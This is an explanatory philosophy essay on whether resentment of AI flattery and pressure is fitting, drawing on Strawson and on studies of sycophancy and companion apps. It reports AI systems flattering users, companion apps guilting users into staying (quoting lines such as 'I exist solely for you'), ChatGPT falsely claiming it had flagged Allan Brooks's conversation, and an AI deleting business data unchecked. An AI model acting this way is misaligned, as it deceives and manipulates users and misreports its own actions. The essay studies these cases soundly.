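# Are users' resentment and sense of betrayal at AI flattery fitting?

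## What it means to ask whether resentment of AI flattery is fitting

AI flattery is praise or agreement from an AI system that is based on what the user would like to hear rather than on the merits. Researchers usually call this tendency sycophancy. AI pressure is a related kind of output that uses guilt, neediness or urgency to push a user, for instance to stay in a conversation. People who find out that a chatbot flattered or pressured them sometimes resent it, feel betrayed, or want somebody to apologise. Much of the philosophical work on such feelings between people goes back to P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*. Philosophers ask whether a feeling is fitting, meaning correct about its object. It is not obvious whether resentment of AI flattery is fitting, because resentment is a response to somebody's disregard and it is unclear who, if anyone, disregarded the user.

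### Three test cases

The business plan, the poem and the goodbye are invented cases, though the last draws on messages from real apps.

A baker wants to open a café. Her business plan assumes three hundred customers a day on a street where the shop next door gets eighty, and she asks a general-purpose AI assistant whether the plan is sound. It replies with a page of praise, calling the plan exceptional and the forecast realistic. She puts in £40,000 of savings, and the café closes after seven months. Afterwards she gives the assistant the same document but describes it as a rival's, and this time it lists the customer forecast as the first of several flaws. If the assistant had missed the flaw both times, it would have been a poor tool, but its praise would not have been flattery.

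A retired man writes a twelve-line poem about his late brother and asks an AI assistant for an opinion. It tells him the poem belongs among the finest elegies in English, and he is happy for a week. Then, out of curiosity, he submits a limerick about his neighbour's hedge and receives almost the same sentences. Although he had not published the poem, spent any money on it, or even shown it to his family, he feels like a fool and is angry.

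A woman using a companion app, a program that plays the part of a friend or partner, types that she is going to bed. The app replies, "You're leaving already?" When she repeats herself, it responds, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" She stays for another half hour, mostly apologising, and the next morning she is furious.

Both of those lines come from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), an audit of six popular companion apps. The researchers sent each app two hundred farewells, each after a short conversation in which another AI model wrote the user's side. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies contained at least one of six manipulative tactics, including guilt, hints that the user was about to miss something, and role-played physical restraint. PolyBuzz had the highest rate, at 59%, and Chai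 the lowest of the five, at 13.5%. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, produced none, and including it would lower the average to about 31%. The apps may have changed since 2025. The audit also cannot show whether anyone at these companies wrote or chose the messages, although the five companies sell extras or advertising and so gain when users stay.

### What resentment responds to

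Strawson was writing about free will, and in particular about whether blame would still make sense if determinism were true. Before discussing punishment and moral condemnation, he looked at the reactive attitudes, which are the feelings people have in dealing with each other directly, such as gratitude, resentment, forgiveness and hurt. His main observation, which he admitted was a commonplace, was that people care very much what others' conduct reveals about their attitudes, apart from what the conduct does. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he does it out of contempt, but only the contempt makes you resent him in that particular way. Similarly, if someone benefits you by accident while pursuing a plan of his own, the benefit is welcome but gives you no reason to thank him.

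Resentment, in this sense, is anger at someone for showing you ill will or too little regard. A person's quality of will is the regard or disregard that their conduct expresses. One way to tell resentment from frustration at a bad outcome is by what would end the feeling. If the baker is only frustrated, getting her £40,000 back would be enough. If she resents someone, the money might not change how she feels, but learning that nobody had treated her carelessly ought to end her resentment, even if she never recovers the money.

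Strawson thought that resentment rests on a demand for some degree of goodwill from the people we deal with. How much we can demand depends on the relationship. It is reasonable to expect your brother, but not a stranger on a train, to take an interest in your poem. Whether a user's resentment of AI flattery is fitting therefore depends largely on whether there is anyone from whom the user can demand goodwill, and on whether the relationship is more like a client's with an adviser or a shopper's with a vending machine.

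Strawson also noticed that sometimes the injury lies mainly or entirely in the display of an attitude, as with deliberate rudeness or insult. If resentment always required some further loss, the retired man in the poem example would have nothing to resent. On Strawson's account, his resentment could still be fitting if the false praise expressed somebody's disregard for him.

### Excuse, exemption and the objective attitude

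An excuse is a fact showing that a responsible agent's act did not express ill will or disregard. Strawson's examples include the everyday phrases "He didn't know" and "He was pushed". For example, a man cooks dinner for a friend who does not turn up, and he resents her until he learns that her train broke down in a tunnel with no phone signal. He still sees her as a responsible agent who owes him consideration, but he now knows that she never failed to give it.

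An exemption shows that a being is not, or not now, an appropriate target of resentment at all. Suppose a three-year-old says that her grandmother's present is ugly. She knew what the words meant and nobody made her say them, so she has no excuse. Her grandmother lets it go anyway, because it makes no sense to hold a three-year-old to the demand for regard. Strawson also counted severe mental illness and some temporary states in which a person "wasn't himself" as exemptions. He treated young children as a mixed case because their parents train and manage them while increasingly treating them as people who can answer for what they do.

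When someone is exempt, people tend to take what Strawson called the objective attitude. They regard the person as a thing to manage, treat or avoid, and feel neither resentment nor gratitude. They can take this attitude toward ordinary adults too, at least for a while. A family that seats a quarrelsome uncle at the far end of the table and steers the talk away from politics is managing him. They may fear him, pity him or even love him in some way, but while they are only managing him, they neither resent nor forgive him. In Strawson's phrase, one may fight such a person but not quarrel with him, since a quarrel involves reasoning with the other side.

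A defence of the flattery in the business plan could be an excuse or an exemption, and each has to prove something different. Developers who protest that they had no way of knowing their assistant would praise bad forecasts are offering an excuse. They accept that they are the sort of beings one can resent, so the argument is about what they knew. Someone who says "it is only software" is claiming something more like an exemption, but the category fits awkwardly because Strawson's exempt agents are human beings whom illness or immaturity keeps out of ordinary relationships. He had no occasion to consider a program that converses fluently and may never have been a candidate for resentment.

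### Fittingness, and what it is easy to confuse with it

Fear fits what is dangerous, and resentment fits someone who has shown the resenter too little regard. A feeling can be of the right kind but out of proportion, as when a person fears a wasp as much as a tiger. Whether a feeling fits depends on how things are, which may differ from how they look. The man with the spoiled dinner had fairly good grounds for his resentment before the phone call, but it was still mistaken.

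Whether a feeling is understandable is a question about its causes. Strawson himself set the general causes of the reactive attitudes apart from the conditions in which they seem "natural or reasonable or appropriate", though that phrase still runs together several things that later philosophers have pulled apart. Elizabeth Cargile Williams, a philosopher writing in the Blog of the APA's *Rage Against the Machine* (2023), describes being incensed at a supermarket self-checkout that misreads the weight of the shopping and locks until an attendant has checked for theft. Williams felt that the episode put their honesty in question. Plenty of shoppers will know the feeling. Knowing it does not establish that the checkout held any opinion of Williams, and the retired man's anger is in the same position. One can see exactly why he feels it and still have to ask whether anyone slighted him. (Williams,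 for what it is worth, doubts that all such reactions to machines are irrational.)

Whether resentment is useful is a separate question from whether it is fitting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* notes that a reward for wanting something does not show that the thing is desirable, and the same holds for anger. The baker's resentment might get her to hire an accountant next time, and a great many angry users might get a company to retrain its model. These results would be just as good if the company had done nothing wrong, so we cannot use them to judge whether the anger is correct. In Strawson's lecture, opponents of the view that blame is justified by its good effects on behaviour make a similar complaint, that efficacy is not even "the right sort of basis" for it. Uselessness does not count against fit either. Resentment that keeps the woman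 in the goodbye example awake for a second night does her no good, but it may be entirely accurate.

Whether a feeling is fitting is most easily confused with whether it is morally good to have. Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned against this confusion in a 2000 paper. In Yao's account of their argument, an emotion's moral propriety and its fittingness are "logically distinct", and a philosopher who infers one directly from the other may be committing what they called the moralistic fallacy. Their standard illustration is humour. Even if it may be wrong to laugh at a racist or sexist joke, the joke may be funny, so there can be reasons of fit to be amused by it, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*.

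People could commit this fallacy in either direction about the poem. A friend might tell the retired man that it is petty to hold a grudge over harmless praise. Perhaps it is, but that would not show that nobody slighted him. Another friend might tell him that a self-respecting person gets angry at such treatment. That may be good advice about character, but it assumes that he was slighted.

Resentment differs from amusement because it is about a moral matter, somebody's failure to show due regard. Moral facts about the supposed flatterer, such as what a company owes to people who ask its product for advice, therefore bear on whether the resentment fits. Moral facts about the resenter's having the feeling, such as its pettiness, its self-respect or the bad example it sets, have no bearing on whether it fits.

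Strawson held that the reactive attitudes as a whole come with human life and need no outside justification. But he also held that we can review particular cases from within the practice, such as resentment at someone who trod on your hand by accident, so his view leaves room to ask whether a particular case of resentment is fitting. It is harder to say whether a user's resentment of AI flattery is another such case or stretches the practice to something it was never about, and we can't settle it from his text.

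### How a language model comes to flatter

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of a text, using an enormous quantity of human writing. The resulting model can continue almost any text plausibly. Its training data includes harsh reviews and rejection letters, but also book-jacket blurbs, thank-you notes and the comments people leave under their friends' poems. A model that has learned to imitate all of this can therefore give a candid answer or a flattering one to the same request. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie et al., 2025) names training data as one source of AI sycophancy, along with training objectives and product design.

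Human ratings can then make a model more flattering. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. From many such comparisons, developers build a reward model, a second program that scores answers so that a wider gap in score predicts a larger majority among raters. They then adjust the language model toward high-scoring answers, with a penalty that limits how far it moves from the original. If raters favour agreement, the scores will too. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) proved that optimisation raises the rate of agreement when agreeing answers are over-represented among the high-scoring ones, and their formula shows how a slight bias can grow. Suppose a model at first flatters in half of its replies, raters pick the flattering answer six times in ten, and all flattering answers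 score alike, as do all candid ones. The odds of flattery are then multiplied by 1.5 to the power β, where β measures how hard the developers push toward high scores. At a β of 5, the odds rise from even to about 7.6 to 1, which means flattery in 88% of replies. Optimisation amplifies the bias already in the ratings, so if raters had preferred the candid answer six times in ten, flattery would have become rare.

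Early studies by Perez and colleagues (2022) and Sharma and colleagues (2024) documented sycophancy in language models and found that raters tend to prefer answers that match a user's views. More recent work, such as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), builds on that finding. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The correcting replies scored higher for the rest, and picking the highest-scoring replies to those questions made the output more truthful, so selecting for high scores does not turn every answer into flattery. The results make it credible that a model would agree with the baker's forecast, but they do not show how often commercial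 assistants flatter users. They are also a looser guide to the poem, because the questions tested were factual and had known answers.

An AI can flatter a user without anyone having intended that particular piece of flattery. A rater who once preferred the warmer of two comments on a stranger's essay had never heard of the retired man or his brother. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may find agreement more supportive or may share the user's mistake, and neither involves wanting to deceive anyone. The engineers who trained the reward model did not write the sentence about the finest elegies in English. Du and colleagues contrast this with human flatterers, who praise people on purpose to get something from them.

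People at a company still decided to train on ratings, how much weight to give them, and that the model was ready for release. Shapira and colleagues mention a 2025 public account in which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, attributed a lapse of this kind to too much weight on short-term preference signals, and staff set weights of that sort. In the goodbye case, the company also had a commercial reason to like the result. A person can show disregard through a policy without having any individual in mind, as a landlord does by never checking the boilers. Whether the choices behind AI flattery show such disregard depends on the people who made them.

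### Separating the questions

In Strawson's framework, the baker's resentment is fitting only if someone was capable of regard for her and showed too little of it. The framework leaves open how much of a mind that takes, and whether carelessness is enough when no one meant the words. Betrayal seems to require trust as well. One can resent a rude stranger, but a stranger can hardly betray someone who never trusted them. Philosophers disagree about what trust is and whether it can extend to a machine.

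Whether resentment is fitting also depends on its target. Williams considered a list of machines that had provoked or delighted them, and asked whether the feelings were responses to the machines, the designers or some mixture. They concluded that it probably varies with the technology. A flattered user could resent the system, the company, the staff who trained the system, or the other people whose ratings rewarded agreement. Users could also resent themselves, since they may have been seeking a compliment. Resentment could be fitting toward one of these targets and not the others, and a person may well direct it at the wrong one.

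If the baker's resentment fits someone, that is some evidence that somebody wronged her, which is different from harming her. She was harmed, meaning left worse off, because she is £40,000 poorer whoever is at fault. She was wronged only if somebody violated a duty owed to her in particular, which would give her a complaint of her own. The retired man has no loss to point to, so any complaint he has must rest on how somebody treated him.

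## What flattered and pressured users feel, and whom they blame

Very few researchers have asked flattered users whether they feel resentment. Psychologists have measured related reactions, such as how much people trust a flattering model, how angry they get at a pushy one, and how they assign blame when an AI system does damage. Journalists have followed a few people whose trust in a chatbot collapsed. There is the least evidence about how users react when they first discover the flattery.

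### Liking the flattery

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared human advisers with eleven language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements describing doubtful conduct, such as copying a supervisor's signature. They counted how often each model endorsed what the person had done or planned to do. One forum user had hung bags of rubbish on a tree after finding no bins in a park. The top human comment explained that visitors to a park without bins should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the user's intention to clean up "commendable".

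The researchers chose only forum posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. The models sided with those writers 51% of the time on average. They endorsed the questionable conduct in 47% of cases.

The study's best-known figure, that AI models affirm users "49% more often" than humans do, is easy to misread. On the advice requests, human respondents endorsed the person's action 39% of the time. A 49% increase would bring that to about 58%, but a preprint of the study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues' *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), lists rates between 77% and 94% for the models, with an average of 87%. The gap is about 48 percentage points, and the models endorsed users more than twice as often as people did. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* gives the figure as "49 percent more often" in the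 text and as percentage points under the chart. The article in *Science* does not explain how the 49 was calculated. It may be the average of the results for the three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47), which is 48.7.

These rates also leave out replies that took no clear stand, which were most of the replies to the advice requests. GPT-4o clearly endorsed the user 577 times, clearly objected 55 times, and did neither in 2,349 replies. Counting all replies, it clearly endorsed the user 19% of the time, compared with 12% for the human advisers. All but two of the models still have clearly higher endorsement rates than people on this measure, but the gap is much smaller.

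Cheng and colleagues tested how such replies affect people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes from the forum, and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people each recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's conduct as either justified or unjustified, regardless of what the participant had done.

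People who talked to the approving version rated themselves 25% more "in the right" than people who talked to the disapproving one, and were 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where people rated themselves 43 and 62% more in the right and were 21 and 28% less willing to repair things. In letters to the other person in the conflict, three quarters of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted some fault, compared with half of those who had received approval.

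The participants also thought better of the model that flattered them. They rated its replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to come back to it. They also trusted it more. The trust questionnaire covered both competence and moral qualities, and the flattering version scored 6 to 9% higher on the moral questions taken together, which were about whether the model was truthful and genuine and had integrity and goodwill. Strawson thought people demand goodwill of one another. The participants apparently found more of it, or something close to it, in a program that would have taken their side whatever they had done.

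One weakness of the comparison is that neither version of the model was candid. The critical model was instructed to disapprove, so its replies reflected the merits no better than the flattering model's did, and part of the difference in trust may only show that people dislike being scolded. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. When they tried neutral replies, readers often mistook them for approval.

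Even so, the ratings help explain why resentment of flattery is not more common, since people who take the praise to be honest see nothing to resent. In the live experiment, participants described the flattering model as objective or unbiased about as often as the critical one (in 7% and 8% of their written comments, respectively). Reminding people that the adviser is a machine does little to reduce its influence. In the experiment where the researchers told half of the participants that a human had written the reply, those participants rated it about one point higher for moral trust, but the reply swayed both groups about equally.

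Users therefore usually have to discover flattery before they can resent it. The baker and the retired man each found out by giving the assistant something else to judge, but most users never run such a test. In the live experiment, the researchers told participants at the end that they had fixed the model's opinion in advance. By then the participants had already filled in their ratings, and the study did not measure how they felt afterwards. The preprint suggests that preferences may change once people can see the flattery, as they do when a confidant turns out to be insincere. That is a reasonable guess, but none of these experiments tested it.

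### Allan Brooks finds out

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter and father of three who lives near Toronto, made the discovery after three weeks. He was 47 and had no history of mental illness. According to Futurism, he had used ChatGPT for years for ordinary things like recipes and financial advice. On 6 May 2025, his eight-year-old son's question about pi led him into a conversation with ChatGPT about mathematics.

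Over 300 hours of conversation, Brooks wrote some 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. It treated his remarks as the beginnings of a new mathematical framework, which it named "Chronoarithmics", and told him he had "shattered the ceiling" and that his work could break standard encryption. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Hill and Freedman, 2025), a *New York Times* article based on the full chat history, reports that Brooks repeatedly asked whether any of this was real and that ChatGPT reassured him each time. He came to believe he was under surveillance and contacted cybersecurity agencies to warn them. His health, work and family life suffered. Eventually he described the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, whose answer helped him see that it was baseless.

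Brooks kept asking for the truth, which matters in judging his case. A user who fished for compliments instead could hardly be surprised to get them, and might reasonably be told to blame himself.

When one user stopped believing the flattery, he complained to ChatGPT itself. "You literally convinced me I was some sort of genius," he wrote, in a message reproduced on Is My AI Alive, a website about such experiences. He told it, "You've made me so sad," and called himself "just a fool with dreams and a phone".

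Brooks also told ChatGPT to report itself. It replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review", according to Briefly's *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. Steven Adler, who worked on safety at OpenAI for nearly four years and left in late 2024, obtained the whole transcript from Brooks. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* describes it as longer than all seven Harry Potter books combined. Adler found that ChatGPT had falsely told Brooks several times that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI, according to Nolan (2025), in Fortune China's *“AI妄想症”正在蔓延*. Brooks was complaining that ChatGPT had kept telling him what he wanted to hear, and it responded by doing so again.

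Nolan writes that Brooks later told the *Times* he felt deeply betrayed by the technology and was afraid he had an undiagnosed mental disorder. He blamed more than one party. In his message to ChatGPT, he addresses it as "you", as he might a friend who had let him down, and also calls himself a fool. By March 2026 he was suing OpenAI. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a profile of Brooks in *Toronto Life*, reports his claim that the company's product drew him into delusion and destroyed his reputation. The suit alone does not show that he had moved his anger from the program to the firm, because someone could sue over such losses without resenting anybody.

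OpenAI told the *Times* that it was "focused on getting scenarios like role play right" and was investing in better model behaviour over time, according to *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral*, DT Next's reprint of the article.

Brooks's case is extreme. Most flattered users get an inflated opinion of an essay or a business plan without losing touch with reality. They don't necessarily feel a milder version of what Brooks felt, and many may feel nothing worse than embarrassment. But his case shows that an adult who knew he was typing to a program could still address it as "you" and accuse it of having done something to him.

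### Wanting the warm model back

Other users felt betrayed because they lost a model they had found warm. On 7 August 2025, the day before the *Times* published its article about Brooks, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users found the new model cold. Some protested that they had lost a friend or companion, and that the company had betrayed them by removing it without warning. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Users of Replika, one of the companion apps that De Freitas and colleagues audited, had earlier reported reactions resembling grief when the app removed its erotic role-play feature.

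Brooks and the protesters both spoke of betrayal, but Brooks blamed the chatbot for misleading him, while the protesters blamed the company for taking the chatbot away from them. Some of what the protesters missed may well have been flattery. If so, they were like Cheng and colleagues' participants, who trusted the model that agreed with them and had not yet learned of any reason to stop. A company that made its model more candid to protect people like Brooks could expect the change to anger people like the protesters.

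The number of angry users is a poor measure of how many people a company has flattered. Users who have not noticed the flattery do not complain about it, and some of the loudest complaints come from people who want it to continue.

### Anger at a clinging goodbye

Unlike flattery, pressure is often visible to users as it happens, for example when an app sends messages begging them to stay. After auditing real companion apps, De Freitas and colleagues ran experiments on how such messages affect users.

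In the first experiment, 1,161 people chatted for fifteen minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on OpenAI's GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a plain farewell or one of five manipulative lines taken from the audit. Participants could then leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

After the plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and hardly anyone wrote more. The plea from the goodbye example ("I exist solely for you, remember?") kept them for 42 seconds. The most effective line was much gentler. When Jessie said she had one more thing to say before they went, people stayed for 98 seconds and sent between three and four more messages.

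Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" line. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. Anger played a part with all five tactics. It led people to write more without making them stay longer, which suggests they were telling Jessie off as they left. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had written back, and about 15% of those people objected to what Jessie had said. The share was 21% after the "I exist solely for you" plea and 33% after a line in which Jessie grabbed the user's arm, to which one participant replied, "Are you threatening me?"

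More people responded politely than protested. Over half of those who answered the plea were courteous, and one reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough". The woman in the goodbye example, who spends half an hour apologising, is an exaggerated case of this. The experiment gives less support to her guilt, since guilt did not explain the extra time or messages in any condition. But the participants had known Jessie for about fifteen minutes, and guilt may take longer to develop.

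It is harder to say whether the anger was resentment. The questionnaire asked people whether they felt angry, aggravated or mad, and a person could feel all three about a jammed door. De Freitas and colleagues explain the anger as reactance, psychologists' term for the irritation people feel when something threatens their freedom to act. People can feel reactance without thinking that anyone has shown them disregard.

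Some participants later discussed the study on Reddit, and their remarks come closer to resentment. They called the chatbot "clingy" and "possessive", and compared it to false friends and abusive former partners. People do not usually describe a faulty object this way. But some of them were plainly joking, and a person can compare a machine to an ex-girlfriend without believing that it has an attitude toward anyone.

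In a later experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a single exchange from an app by an invented firm called Companiona, and asked them to rate, from 0 to 100, whether the firm deserved to be sued and whether it should be liable. The average score for deserving a lawsuit was 17 after a neutral goodbye ("Okay. That's all for now") and after the "one more thing" line, 31 after the needy plea, and 37 after the arm-grabbing line. The liability scores are harder to interpret, because even the neutral goodbye scored 58. Either people are very ready to hold firms liable, or many of them misunderstood the question.

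So the tactic that did most to keep people in the conversation brought the company almost no blame. Participants noticed it to a degree, since they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but they blamed the company more when the tactic was needy or forceful.

### Where the blame goes

The Companiona experiment included only the firm as a possible target of blame. Other researchers have let people choose among several targets, including the AI system itself, but not in cases of flattery.

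Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) recruited 199 Americans as mock jurors. Each juror read two of four stories in which generative AI had contributed to an accidental harm: a cloned voice that scammers used to fake a kidnapping, a bad weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and the deletion of a business's data. The jurors first learned a simplified legal test of fault, based on whether a party took less care than it should have, whether the harm would have happened without it, and whether the harm was foreseeable. They then divided the fault by percentage among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI system. After that, the researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear legal fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

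In the first round, 36% of the jurors gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one story. One assigned it 65% of the fault for deleting the business's data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it a smaller share and added that "it is up to the deployer to teach it". The AI system received some fault in about 40% of the judgments on the leaked manuscript story but in fewer than 10% of those on the weight-loss plan story.

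At the end, Nguyen and colleagues asked all the jurors how far the AI systems they use every day can plan and control themselves, and how far those systems can feel pleasure and pain. The answers were barely related to blaming the AI, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.11, too weak to distinguish from chance. Two thirds of the jurors rated AI at zero on both questions about feeling. It seems that many people can find an AI system at fault while believing that it has no feelings. It is therefore doubtful that their blame amounts to resentment, which is a response to someone's attitudes. It may be closer to an engineer's judgment that a valve was at fault for a flood.

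In the second round, the jurors could no longer blame the AI system, and they reassigned its share of the fault in different ways. Three jurors had each first given the victim 10% of the fault for the leaked manuscript, the company 40%, the user 35% and the AI system 15%. One then moved the AI system's entire 15% to the company. Another spread it over the other three parties in proportion to the fault they already had, which raised the victim's share to 12%. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, and lowered the company's to 30%.

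Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI system's share of the blame goes to anyone other than the company. This happened in 71 of the 97 judgments that had given the AI some fault, or 73%. The definition rests on the view that the company should answer for everything its system does, which only some lawyers defend. If jurors may scale up the remaining shares in proportion, as the second juror did, leakage drops to 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. The researchers report both figures, and the lower one is the safer evidence that people actively shift blame onto the victim or the user.

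In each of the four stories, the user and the victim are different people, but the baker is both. If jurors treated her case like the others, they could shift blame from the AI system to her, both for typing the question and for not checking the answer. Nobody has run that experiment, and flattery might change the result, since people may feel sorrier for someone a machine deceived than for someone who used it carelessly.

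Earlier experiments summarised by Nguyen and colleagues had mixed results on how harshly people judge machines. In one, people blamed a human, a group, and an AI-run robot roughly equally. In a study of driving, Awad and colleagues found that people blamed the automated partner less than the human driver when both had made mistakes, but Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested. When Lima and colleagues asked who was responsible for harm caused by machines, respondents named both developers and users but expected developers to pay more.

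The mock jurors were also judging strangers' misfortunes. Strawson calls resentment on someone else's behalf "indignation", and jurors who calmly assign percentages of fault may feel neither resentment nor indignation. People who feel wronged themselves might divide the fault quite differently.

### From reactions to fit

Even if all 199 mock jurors had blamed the AI system, that would have shown only how readily people blame such systems. It would not have shown whether the system deserved the blame, just as a survey of passengers' fear of flying doesn't show whether their plane is in danger.

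A follower of Strawson might object that if people in general came to resent chatbots, there would be no further fact for them to get wrong. But Strawson allowed that particular cases of resentment can be corrected, and the man with the spoiled dinner was mistaken no matter how many people would have felt the same. A survey can therefore count how many users are angry but can't establish whether their anger rests on a mistake.

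Experiments could at least establish whether flattered users feel resentment or only frustration. Researchers could let people discover that a model had flattered them, then tell some that its makers had taken every reasonable precaution and refund the others' losses. Resentment should ease mainly in those told about the precautions, and frustration mainly in those refunded.

Experiments can also expose reactions that are hard to defend together. People recognised the "one more thing" line as manipulative, but thought Companiona no more deserving of a lawsuit for it than for a neutral goodbye. The needy plea is arguably worse, because it plays on guilt as well as ignoring the user's wish to leave. It is much harder to argue that the "one more thing" line deserves no extra blame at all, so some participants were probably too easy on the firm. The juror who raised the victim's share from 10%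 to 25% is open to a similar challenge, having learned a rule about who can bear legal fault but nothing new about what the victim had done.

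## Whether resentment can fit the AI system itself

Some flattered or pressured users get angry at the program and tell it so. The simplest argument that they are making a mistake has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Resentment fits only a being that has shown the resenter ill will or too little regard.
2. Only a being that can recognise other people's claims can show them ill will or too little regard.
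3. Present AI systems cannot recognise anyone's claims.
4. Therefore, resentment of present AI systems is unfitting.

A claim, in this sense, is something a person can demand of others. If the baker pays an adviser to assess her plan, she has a claim to an honest answer. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who thinks users can fittingly resent a chatbot must reject at least one of them. The argument applies only to the system, since the people who build and sell it can recognise a customer's claims.

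### Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility

The philosopher David Shoemaker divides responsibility into three kinds and links each to different feelings. Suppose the baker had taken her plan to a man at her bank who hates disappointing people, and he had called the forecast realistic.

She might think less of him for it. Shoemaker calls this kind of responsibility attributability. It concerns a person's character, meaning what they care about over time, and people respond to it with admiration or disdain. Her disdain would be unfair if the man is normally blunt and praised the plan only because he had been up all night with a sick child.

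She might also demand to know why he expected three hundred customers a day. This is answerability, which concerns how well someone weighs reasons. The feelings typically tied to it are regret and pride, which people mostly have about their own decisions.

If she is angry that he let her risk her savings to spare himself an awkward conversation, she is holding him accountable. Accountability concerns regard, or how far a person takes other people's interests into account, and the feelings associated with it are resentment and indignation. It also involves confrontation, so she should be able to tell him why she is aggrieved, and he should be able to see that he did wrong.

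A person can be responsible in one of these ways but not another. On Shoemaker's view, a psychopath who cannot appreciate why his cruelty was wrong is not accountable for it, but others can still disdain his character. *Artificial Moral Responsibility* (Tigard 2021) extended the scheme to machines. According to *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin 2021), Tigard suggests that an artificial agent with one of the relevant features could be responsible in that respect, even if it had no regard for anyone.

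The case for exempting AI systems altogether covers the same three kinds of responsibility. An AI system cares about nothing, so its output cannot reveal what it cares about, and any values it seems to stand for come from the people who designed it. It cannot weigh reasons, so although engineers may be able to trace what caused an output, there is no judgement behind it to criticise. It also cannot consider a user's interests or see things from her side, so it cannot show her poor regard. On this view, the chatbot is exempt rather than excused, and someone who disdains or resents it is like a driver who accuses the car of refusing to start on purpose.

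This case is more convincing for a car than for a chatbot. A system's values may be its own even though designers gave it those values. The man at the bank may have got his horror of disappointing people from his mother, but he is still the kind of man who tells customers what they want to hear. The ease with which people can change a chatbot's behavior is a better reason to doubt that it has a character. Cheng and colleagues turned GPT-4o from approving to disapproving by changing only its instructions. An actor can switch roles as quickly, but he has commitments of his own that outlast the play, and it is unclear whether a model has any.

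Unlike a car, a chatbot can also give reasons. If the baker asks the assistant why it called the forecast realistic, it may mention rising demand for coffee, but this explanation may have nothing to do with what produced the praise. ChatGPT told Allan Brooks that it had reported their conversation when it had not, so its statements about its own workings deserve little trust. People also invent reasons for their decisions, sometimes without noticing. But there is usually other evidence that a human adviser weighed reasons, such as his steering his own family away from opening cafés.

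Even if users could fittingly disdain a chatbot as a toady, disdain differs from resentment. The retired man could conclude that the assistant is a worthless judge of poetry and a creep without thinking that it had failed to consider him.

### Protest, values and training

Premise 1 assumes that resentment is about somebody's regard for the resenter. Some philosophers think of blame as a form of protest, a refusal to let bad treatment pass as acceptable. Protest seems easier to justify than resentment, since the woman in the goodbye example could object to the app's plea without first deciding what the app is. But people generally protest to somebody. Villagers who lie down in front of bulldozers hope that someone at the transport ministry will notice. The woman's protest may likewise make sense as an objection to what a company lets its product do, but that would not show that resentment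 fits the product itself.

Williams, the philosopher who was furious at the self-checkout, also describes a case closer to the goodbye. In the Blog of the APA, Williams recalls coming to resent the stream of notifications from LinkedIn, the professional networking site, and the long process of cutting them down to a reasonable number. They felt "manipulated and used". The app was working, and Williams distinguishes such cases from anger at a machine that simply fails to work. Williams suggests that people are reacting to the values and reasons that machines express in everyday dealings.

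Settings that take ten minutes to find are indeed evidence that somebody cared more about keeping the user's attention than about her convenience. But a speed bump is similar evidence that somebody cared more about children's safety than about drivers' comfort. A driver might resent the council for that choice, but it would be odd to resent the bump as well. An object can therefore be evidence of someone's priorities without having any priorities itself.

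Gogoshin challenges premise 1 more radically, arguing that praise and blame respond to whether someone can behave as morality requires, not to what goes on in their mind. Gogoshin imagines a man who breaks a promise to help a friend move house because he wants to watch the end of a match at a sports bar. The friend discovers his motive and resents him. The resentment hurts, which makes him less likely to do it again, but it doesn't give him the reason breaking the promise was wrong, because that reason already existed. Gogoshin concludes that praise and blame directly shape only behaviour, and that people are in effect "programming one another". On this view, a robot that reliably followed moral rules would meet the standard that people actually apply to each other.

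Resentment can still be about motives rather than behaviour even though nobody can observe another person's mind directly, just as a doctor who judges by symptoms can still be treating the disease. In Gogoshin's own example, the friend's resentment depends on the man's motive, and it would have had no basis if the man had been in hospital. Gogoshin also accepts that deserving blame takes more than this behavioural kind of responsibility, including some knowledge and control.

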